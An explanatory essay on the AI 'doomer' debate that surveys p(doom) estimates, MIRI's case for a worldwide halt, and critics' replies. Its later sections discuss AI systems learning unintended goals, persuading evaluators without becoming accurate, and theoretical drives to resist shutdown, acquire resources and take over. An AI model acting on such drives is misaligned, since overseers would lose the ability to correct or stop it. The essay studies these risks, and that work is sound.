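# Are the harms of advanced AI too hard to prevent? What AI doomers claim, and the arguments for and against

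## What is an AI doomer, and what would count as preventing the harm?

An AI doomer is someone who thinks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may well cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Most people who use the label mean it as a criticism. They use it loosely, and it covers both researchers who put the chance of disaster at one in ten and campaigners who put it above nine in ten. Some people also use it to mean someone who believes that nothing can prevent the disaster, though few of those called doomers believe this.

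The worry is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers run a training process that adjusts the connections in a large network until its outputs improve, rather than writing out the rules the system follows, and they cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts, some of them nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The leading companies say they aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the technical side of AI risk for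 two decades.

### Three meanings of "doomer"

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on an explanatory site run by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer.

The mildest claim is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies believe this. In May 2023, hundreds of them signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

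Some people hold the stronger view that extinction is highly probable. They expect prevention to fail but think it is still worth attempting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is the best-known example.

In its strongest sense, "AI doomer" means someone who believes that extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. "Doomer" often implies this kind of fatalism in arguments about climate change, and readers who first met the word there may assume it means the same for AI. AISafety.info considers this view rare in the AI debate.

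It is hard to say exactly how common each view is among experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 graduate students, published authors and other professionals in AI. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Only 7% said that nobody should ever build AI that outdoes the best human scientists. Mild concern is therefore common in the field, including among people who think the risks are generally overstated. The sample is weak, since about nine in ten of the people Field wrote to did not answer, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to. Field also did not ask whether disaster was inevitable. The claim that fatalists are rare rests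 on the judgement of people who know the debate, who could easily miss fatalists because fatalists have no cause to campaign for.

People have also applied "doomer" to claims that have nothing to do with extinction, such as that AI will doom artists to unemployment, or even that AI is doomed to stay weak. Many so-called doomers are optimistic about technology in general but not about AI. The word is also used in political attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. TechTarget found that the term is used more often as an insult than as a name people choose for themselves.

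### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but AlphaGo Zero, a program that only plays the board game Go, gives some idea of the gap. In three days, it went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business and military planning. MIRI expects one to arrive soon after AI reaches the human level, partly because AI can help build better AI. Writers often call the human-level stage artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it differently. Field's definition, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is already close to superintelligence.

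Alignment means getting an AI system to have, and act on, the goals its makers intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two small experiments that show how it can fail. In one, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Both behaviors had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the agent's training record which one it had learned. In the other experiment, people gave an AI system feedback on its answers. The system became better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but its accuracy did not improve.

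In the first error, the system learned the wrong lesson from good training, and in the second, the reward only roughly matched what the trainers wanted. Both are harmless in a game, because someone notices and retrains the system. People who fear superintelligence worry about a similar error in a system more capable than the people who would have to notice it. That is why discussions of alignment usually include oversight, which means watching what AI systems do and being able to correct or stop them. Good oversight can catch a failure of alignment, but if both fail, there may be no other safeguard.

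### p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in online discussion, and reached a much wider public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this alongside older estimates of 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

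These numbers are estimates of different things. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's has no date and does not specify the outcome. *Doom* can mean either that everyone dies or that humanity survives with no real say over its future. *Levels of Doom*, an online essay, calls the second case disempowerment and says that confusing the two has caused much fruitless argument. Hinton has said that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that the existential threat was more than 50%.

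Estimates also differ in what they assume people will do. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, assuming governments don't soon make an aggressive policy response. That estimate is compatible with believing that such a response would work, and also with believing that governments will never make one.

A p(doom) alone is therefore not enough to tell whether someone thinks the disaster is avoidable, or what they want done. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed replacing "doomer" with names for four ranges of probability: below 2%, about 2% to 20%, 20% to 80%, and above 80%. He suggests separate names for views on whether and when to build AGI, because two people with the same p(doom) can want opposite policies.

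### The harms in question

The worst harm that doomers fear is human extinction, followed by permanent loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People might survive that, perhaps comfortably, but be unable to change course.

Other harms could happen even if AI does what people tell it to. One is misuse, in which people employ AI for cyberattacks, fraud or the design of biological weapons. Another is mass unemployment, if AI comes to do most work more cheaply than people can. Power could also become concentrated if a few companies or governments use AI to gain an advantage that nobody else can check. Discussions of "doom" often mix different harms together, as Axios noted of misuse and loss of control. But the harms differ in how far people could recover from them. A society can retrain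 workers, tax the owners of the machines or rebuild after a cyberattack, and if it does this badly at first, it can learn from its mistakes. Nobody could recover from extinction, and after a permanent loss of control, people might know exactly what went wrong but be unable to fix it.

The strength of the evidence also varies between harms. Criminals and groups with links to states already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. On employment, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on the total number of jobs, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations such as writing. The case that humans could lose control of AI rests on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not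 yet have the abilities this would require, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. By September Axios was describing dramatic advances over the previous year in autonomy, cyber capability and the use of AI for AI research.

Some critics dispute the harm itself. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that predictions of extinction can't be disproved, as scientific claims must be. In the same report Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, argued that an AI-designed plague would probably fail because every step in assembling a virus has to go right. These are reasons to doubt that the disaster is coming, but they don't bear directly on whether anyone could stop it. Field found that experts tend to fall into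 two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Anyone firmly in the "tool" camp will find prevention much less urgent, since a tool has no goals to get wrong and its owner can switch it off.

### Three kinds of mitigation

Mitigation is anything that lowers the chance or size of a harm, and people in this debate use the word for three quite different kinds of effort.

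One way to prevent the harm is to make the system safe. This includes alignment, inspecting what goes on inside a model, and training it to refuse dangerous requests. It succeeds if the system does not do the harmful thing when it is free to act.

Another way to prevent harm is to limit the damage an AI system can do, whatever its goals. Operators can monitor its actions and deny it access to the internet, bank accounts or power grids. Governments can strengthen hospitals and infrastructure so that society can better withstand any harm that still occurs. Nuclear weapons are an example of limiting what AI can do. RAND Corporation researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present bring about their use, because the systems that command them have strict safeguards. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports this conclusion, along with RAND's warning that it could change if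 militaries involve AI models in decisions about using the weapons. The safeguards would protect against even a badly aligned AI, as long as people keep it out of the command system.

The remaining option is not to build the system at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, propose a treaty in which the United States and China would take the lead. It would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, but people could keep the AI applications they already have. Such a measure is a halt, an enforced stop to development beyond a set level of capability. It differs from a slowdown, in which a company might spend six more months testing a model but would still release it.

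Each approach can fail for reasons that don't affect the others. Alignment may prove too hard scientifically. Limits on a system's access cost money and make it less useful, so operators may loosen them. A halt requires governments that distrust one another to agree, and a way to catch those that cheat.

MIRI's researchers call the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade "extraordinarily low". They do not expect to contain one either, because a machine buried deep underground with no network connection would be useless, and companies are building AI in order to use it. Yet they argue in the same paper that a sufficiently aggressive policy response, by which they mean a worldwide ban, can avert the catastrophe, though they concede that this is "a large ask". A person can thus think that making the system safe is hopeless for now but that not building it is feasible. An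 engineer at an AI company might think the reverse, that researchers will solve alignment in time and that no treaty would ever hold. Either of them could answer yes or no when asked whether the harms of AI are too hard to mitigate, depending on which remedy the question is about.

### Four reasons for thinking the harms unpreventable

There are four main arguments that these harms are too hard to prevent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge some version of each, but they do not conclude that the harms are unpreventable.

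1. The technical problem may be intractable: nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the intended goals or to verify that it has them, and a failed attempt might not allow another.
2. Institutions have incentives against caution, because a company or government that slows down to be careful risks losing ground to a rival that does not.
3. The harms come from the same abilities as the benefits, so that a system able to write useful software can also help to write malware.
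4. People may lose the power to intervene, since by the time the evidence of danger is conclusive, AI may be too capable, too widespread or too deeply embedded in the economy for anyone to withdraw it.

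## Do the people called doomers say the harm cannot be prevented?

Most of the people called doomers say that governments could still prevent the disaster by stopping anyone from building a superintelligence, but that making one safe with current methods is almost impossible. Readers can easily take this to mean that the disaster cannot be prevented, partly because the best-known statement of the position is a book title that omits its conditions, and partly because Yudkowsky once wrote that survival was unattainable.

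### MIRI's *The Problem*

MIRI posted *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on the online forum LessWrong that August. In the first four of the paper's five key points, MIRI's researchers argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals persistently, that present methods would very probably give it the wrong goals, and that it would then have the motive and the ability to destroy humanity. In the fifth, the only hopeful one, they argue for a worldwide ban.

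MIRI's researchers are pessimistic about safety with present methods, but they expect that a superintelligence could in principle be built without these defects. They think it could easily take several generations of researchers to find out how. They doubt that a large emergency research programme would help much, because somebody would have to pick out the few people able to recognise a sound proposal, from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Those few would also have to be free to reject every proposal if none was good enough. MIRI thinks there are not enough such people yet.

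They therefore want a halt at least until scientists agree that a superintelligence can be built without destroying humanity. As a first step, they ask governments to create an "off switch", the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects or impose a general ban. Governments would need to know who is doing the work, keep track of the hardware, and confine advanced projects to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI hopes the off switch will win wider support than a ban, because it would also help with lesser accidents, such as a flood of false information from bots during a health emergency.

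MIRI thinks half measures would fail. If a careful company stopped, that would not stop careless ones, and restrictions in the United States and a few allied countries would leave the rest of the world free to continue. It also thinks humanity probably would not survive waiting for clearer evidence, because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return is.

MIRI believes there is a remedy, though a very demanding one, and its researchers do not predict that governments will adopt it. The researchers warn that even clear evidence of danger might not create the political will to adopt it, because shutting AI down becomes more costly as the economy comes to depend on it.

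### The conditions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The same argument reached a much larger audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The title includes the "if" but neither of these conditions. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares limited his answer to AI that people build soon, with roughly modern methods and roughly the current level of understanding.

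The prediction is conditional, so it would no longer apply if researchers found a different method, if they came to understand what they were building, or if nobody built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares put their hope in the last of these. They write that the default outcome is lethal but the situation is not hopeless, since superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent its creation.

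Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote the last part of their book to how the harm could be prevented. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they point to the Cold War and the depletion of the ozone layer as crises that humanity dealt with. But Yudkowsky has also given a reason to doubt that the Cold War is a good precedent. In the *Transcript* of a question session for Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, he says nobody has used nuclear weapons since they became widespread because no one could profit from starting a nuclear war and everyone knew what would follow. He compares AI to bombs that produce gold until somebody builds one above a certain size, which nobody can calculate, and it kills everyone. If he is right, governments have less reason to stop than they had during the Cold War, and less warning.

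The prediction is confident even with its conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not exaggerating for effect. AI Frontiers reports that they expect even a system about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius to defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. They call the outcome an "easy call" but the details hard to predict, just as one can be sure a strong chess program will beat any human without knowing its moves. Critics can dispute that confidence without treating the two as fatalists. Lawfare's reviewer, for example, quoted the prediction with both of its conditions.

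### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky came much closer to fatalism in an April 2022 post. He announced that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity", and wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, he argued, people should work to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky's recommendation depends on an unusual definition of dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling them adds one unit, or "bit", of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to about 67% doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The first improvement is more than 150 times as large in percentage points, but the two are equal on Yudkowsky's measure, so someone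 who believes the chances are tiny still has a reason to improve them.

He wanted people to keep working on the problem while being honest with themselves about how bad things looked. He said dying with dignity did not mean accepting death and giving up, because that would do nothing for the odds. He warned against plans that work only if some convenient assumption is true, because he thought people who allow themselves one such assumption tend to add more, until they are planning for a world very unlike the real one. He also told readers not to lie to the public to keep up morale, and not to do anything extreme or unethical in desperation, since such schemes would not work anyway. He thought his own understanding of the problem might be wrong in some way that made it easier, and that people who had kept doing serious work would be best placed to take advantage of that.

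Some passages do sound fatalistic. Yudkowsky said he had burned himself out when the chances looked better and was now trying a little less hard. He also wrote that if the most careful companies, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic, both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

The post's date, 1 April, added to the confusion. Yudkowsky ended it with an imaginary reader asking whether it was an April Fool's joke, and his answer left readers to decide. MIRI staff later said that the title was a joke but the pessimism was real, and that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.

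Some people who shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism still disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish was willing to assume that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that the attitude seemed demotivating and depressing, and so a poor way to raise those odds. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still win a losing hand, and a player who needs one plays as if it will come. Ladish and Yudkowsky both wanted people to keep working but disagreed about how to motivate them.

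Yudkowsky took much the same view in the Bankless session in early 2023. A host asked about a remark attributed to a MIRI executive, "We've given up hope, but not the fight." According to the *Transcript*, Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing else to do but pursue mediocre ideas until the world ended. Asked what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, should do, he said it should stop seeking publicity, keep its research secret and look for systems that were easier to align. He expected it to fail even so. AISafety.info distinguishes this belief, that disaster is highly probable but still worth resisting, from fatalism, though listeners understandably missed the difference.

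MIRI's later decisions fit the same reading. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because its leaders had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time unless policy gave researchers longer to do it. By 2025 they were asking for a worldwide ban, which would also address Yudkowsky's 2022 objection that if a careful company stopped, a less careful one would carry on.

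### Yampolskiy and control in principle

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds a stronger view than MIRI. He thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle. Field cites his estimate of a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) groups him with Yudkowsky as people whose estimates approach 100%.

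The two men's numbers are similar, but their positions differ on whether a halt could ever end. If the obstacle is ignorance, as MIRI believes, a halt could end once researchers had learned enough. If control is impossible in principle, as Yampolskiy claims, the halt would have to be permanent. Yampolskiy's claim is also harder to establish, because it has to cover every design anyone could invent, while MIRI needs to show only that present methods are inadequate.

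Even so, "nobody could control this" does not imply "nobody can avoid building it". It is, if anything, the best possible reason not to. The 99% estimate is more troubling on this point. Suppose that a catastrophe of this kind can happen only if somebody builds the system. Then

p(doom) = P(somebody builds it) × P(catastrophe, if somebody builds it).

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so their product can be 99% only if each is at least 99%. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's figure leaves at most a 1% chance that people will refrain, which is very close to a prediction that the disaster will come whatever anyone advises. MIRI's figure of more than 90% doesn't imply this, because it assumes that governments do not respond aggressively.

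There is no standard method for calculating p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, so it would be unwise to read too much into a single number.

### Amodei's description and the replies to it

Critics often describe doomers as people who have decided that the end is certain. One of the Bankless hosts put a common version of this criticism to Yudkowsky, saying that every generation thinks it is the last, that people once feared nuclear weapons in the same way, and that AI is only the latest "death cult". According to the *Transcript*, he answered that we can learn very little from the comparison. Laplace's rule, a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event from past cases, gives 1/(*n* + 2) if the event has never happened in *n* cases. With nuclear weapons as the only past case, that is one third. Counting more false alarms lowers the figure, but he thought that the only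 way to learn whether a technology is dangerous is to study the technology, not the psychology of the people who fear it.

Amodei, who takes the risks seriously, gives a more careful and more influential description in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and, more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

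*The Problem* and the book both say plainly that people can prevent the disaster, so the charge of believing in inevitable doom does not fit them. The charge fits the opening lines of "Death with Dignity", but not the advice that follows. It comes closest to fitting Yampolskiy's 99%, if that is an unconditional forecast. Amodei does not name the people whose tone he describes, and he may have had social media accounts in mind more than any of these authors, so readers cannot check whether his description is fair.

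Later in the essay, Amodei attributes a narrower claim to many doomers: that something in the way developers train powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power or deceive people. The argument is that an AI system trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with almost all of them, and will then seek power outside training too, at humanity's expense. This is much nearer to MIRI's position, although MIRI's researchers say "very likely" where Amodei says "inevitably". Amodei thinks the argument is a vague story about incentives, not proof. In his view, it assumes that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas today's models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing.

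He does accept a milder version, in which AI models are unpredictable, some of their strange behaviour will persist, and some of that will be destructive. He thinks this could endanger humanity as models become more capable, and that people can take the danger seriously without knowing exactly how it would happen. But he believes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in detail in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the passage about a single narrow goal a clear straw man and says that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur. He quotes Yudkowsky explaining that a superintelligence wanting a hundred things would be just as dangerous as one wanting only paperclips, because power helps with a hundred goals as much as with one. Writers use the single-goal example because it makes the reasoning easier to follow.

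Yudkowsky is right that the argument needs an AI that pursues its goals persistently, however many it has. But Amodei's misreading is understandable, since MIRI explains goal-directed behaviour mainly through Stockfish, a chess program whose only aim is to win. Amodei's other point, that real models have a jumble of humanlike motives, is more serious because it casts doubt on whether they will be so persistent. Mowshowitz expects that jumble to fall away as systems become more capable, and compares this to what happens when people become very good at something. His view and the opposite view are both predictions about systems that do not exist yet.

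Mowshowitz and Amodei also disagree about why the public debate turned against caution. Amodei blames alarmist language, while Mowshowitz blames a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, though he admits that people worried about AI made mistakes too. He thinks these mistakes include the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and some proposed laws that would have covered AI models that were too small. Neither offers much evidence about which cause mattered more.

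A deeper disagreement is about who has to prove what. Amodei favours limited rules for now. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger government action will eventually be justified, but he wants more evidence of imminent and specific danger first. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this is backwards because companies should have to show that their work will not destroy the world, rather than critics having to prove that it will. MIRI's further concern is that the evidence Amodei is waiting for might arrive too late to act on.

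Amodei, too, thinks something is inevitable, namely that somebody will build powerful AI. His essay describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". But he thinks people can make the result go well. In terms of the formula above, he treats the first factor as fixed and hopes to lower the second, while MIRI does the reverse, so each side can accuse the other of giving up too early.

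### How common these views are

Prominent people's estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at 0%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, below Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. These figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and they are weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher thinks.

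AI Impacts, a research project, has run the largest surveys of ordinary researchers, questioning thousands of authors at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Field reports that roughly 40% of them gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. This suggests that serious concern is common among people who build these systems, not just among campaigners. But the question measured probability, so we can't tell from the answers how many respondents thought people could prevent the catastrophe. The answers are also dated. Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold because progress has been so rapid, and notes that the release of ChatGPT alone significantly changed what researchers expected.

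Field's own 2025 survey asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, but did not ask for probabilities. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The statements came from earlier interviews with AI experts about the case for existential risk. Field used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews and turned the most common ones into statements. The survey is therefore better suited to finding out why people doubt the danger than to finding people who think the harm cannot be prevented.

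The statement most relevant to prevention was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Only 35% of respondents agreed, and answers varied more than for any other statement. The average was 2.76 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. Safety researchers were the most doubtful, at 1.29. People can disagree with this statement without believing that harm is unpreventable. They might object only to the word "always", or they might think that developers will be unable to switch off a dangerous system but could still decline to build it.

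Two other statements correspond to the split between seeing AI as an agent and as a tool. Of the respondents, 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and 37% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own.

Field suggests that part of the divide comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety advocates should explain the basic concepts first. The survey cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or people who are already worried are more likely to look them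 up. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

When Field asked when people should build AGI, most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". That answer is close to MIRI's proposal for a long delay, and it makes sense only if one believes that people can still control the timing. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their answers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

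## Why might a superintelligence be impossible to make safe?

MIRI's case that present methods cannot make a superintelligence safe has four main steps. Training shapes what an AI system does, but developers cannot use it to install a goal of their choice. A system that behaves well in training may therefore behave differently in new situations. Almost any goal gives it reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown. Finally, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, but the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. The case rests partly on experiments and partly on assumptions, and critics have attacked every step. Yampolskiy's claim that no method could control a superintelligence needs a separate argument.

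### Training and goals

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the national security site Lawfare, describes how developers make a large language model. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. A fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the weights for months as it processes trillions of words. At each step the algorithm measures the model's error on some examples and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it:

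new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

This method is called gradient descent because it uses the gradient, a list of how fast the error grows as each weight increases. Developers choose the examples and the measure of error but not the weights, and nobody can look at 500 billion weights and tell what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behaviour.

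The formula doesn't include a goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect goals to appear anyway, because "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want." They use "want" in a minimal sense. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps because such moves win games, and they count this as wanting to win. They think training a system to finish long, difficult tasks would reward the same habit of steering towards a result. Companies are already trying to build such agents, since they might be useful and profitable.

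*Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay on the book in The Hinternet, objects that much of this makes sense only if the machines become conscious, and that whether a machine really wants anything affects what people should expect it to do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question as one of definition. The chess engine Stockfish partly supports them, since it beats every human player and nobody supposes it is conscious. But Stockfish's programmers gave it the aim of winning, and it plays only one game, so it is a poor guide to whether a model trained on thousands of different tasks will acquire a stable aim that it pursues across all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it will, which becomes more plausible as companies train systems on longer tasks.

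### Good behaviour in training

If a system does acquire goals, two different goals can lead to identical behaviour in every training situation. They then produce the same error, which gives the training algorithm no basis for selecting one over the other. This happened with the coin-collecting agent, so this step of the argument has experimental support, at least in simple settings.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Those cravings would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. The two expect an advanced AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict, and conclude that these are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained."

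Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence's preferences would almost certainly be bad for people. They rely on a counting argument: of all the preferences that would produce friendly behaviour in training, only a tiny fraction would be good for people once the system had power. If *k* out of *N* possible sets of preferences are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is *k*/*N* if training is equally likely to produce any of them. If training favours some kinds of preference over others, the chance could be close to zero or close to one, whatever the count. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that all the sets are equally likely, so their step from "hard to predict" to "almost certainly bad" is an assumption.

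Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the comparison with evolution fails altogether. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, and they think it more closely resembles the way a brain learns. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, test its products and make changes, as AI companies can.

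These are good reasons not to rely on the analogy, but the underlying problem remains. Gradient descent directly adjusted every connection in the coin-collecting agent, and the agent still learned the wrong thing. The moneylending example is also less reassuring than it looks, because medieval merchants grew up with that rule and many of them devised contracts that disguised the interest. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that human preferences could be dangerous too, since a single person who became superintelligent might bring disaster by pursuing selfish ones.

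### Instrumental convergence

The next step in the argument, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why a system with slightly wrong goals would become a threat and not merely a nuisance. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists the intermediate goals that almost any capable system would share: staying powered on, protecting its objectives from change, acquiring resources and improving its own abilities. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess can both do more if they have more computers and nobody turns them off.

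Suppose an AI system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, shutdown ranks first one time in ten, and the other nine times the system does better by staying on. With *n* other outcomes, it does better by staying on in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, so the more outcomes a running system can reach, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

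Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their theorem applies to idealised agents that always find the best possible plan. It describes the proportion of goals that favour keeping options open, but doesn't predict which goal training will produce. Alex Turner has since warned against using the theorem to forecast how trained systems will behave. He remains worried, and told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that 25% was his own estimate, although he thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

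Some goals also give a system reasons to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose its plan has an even chance of being worth +10 or −20 to the person. Going ahead is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves the switch with someone who knows the answer, that person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, for an average of +5. So the robot prefers to leave the switch alone. The result depends on the robot caring about what the person wants, remaining unsure about it, and trusting the person's judgement. A superintelligence that thought it knew better would lose the incentive, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to give a system the right kind of goal in the first place.

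Arepo (2026), who writes as an interested amateur, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the idea is too vaguely defined to have made meaningful predictions, and that sweeping predictions made before there is any evidence have a very poor record. The complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to Turner's theorem, which is exact. It has more force against the looser claim that real systems will seek power, because that claim doesn't specify how strongly a system must pursue its goals, or for how long, before the argument applies. For example, an AI system that finishes its task and stops would gain little from seizing power.

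### Having to succeed on the first attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by building a version, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence because of a gap between "before" and "after". Before, the system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can learn from failures. After, a single serious failure is final, so every safety method must already be in place and working, even though nobody has been able to test it under those conditions.

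Kraus describes three comparisons they use to illustrate how hard it would be to make a superintelligence safe. A space probe may reveal its defects only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security must hold against an intelligent opponent looking for a case its designers overlooked. In their view, aligning a superintelligence would combine all three difficulties, and the opponent might be the system itself.

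Barnett and colleagues question whether there is any such gap. They point to the wide range between agents with no power and agents that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through this range too, where people can observe and correct problems. They compare this to genetic engineers making people a little cleverer in each generation, who would have many chances to notice trouble before the enhanced people could defeat everyone else. They also argue that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

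Kraus similarly thinks Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to be a point of no return. They may be thinking of how human intelligence far surpassed that of chimpanzees once brains grew several times larger, but nobody knows whether AI will do the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would cooperate to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

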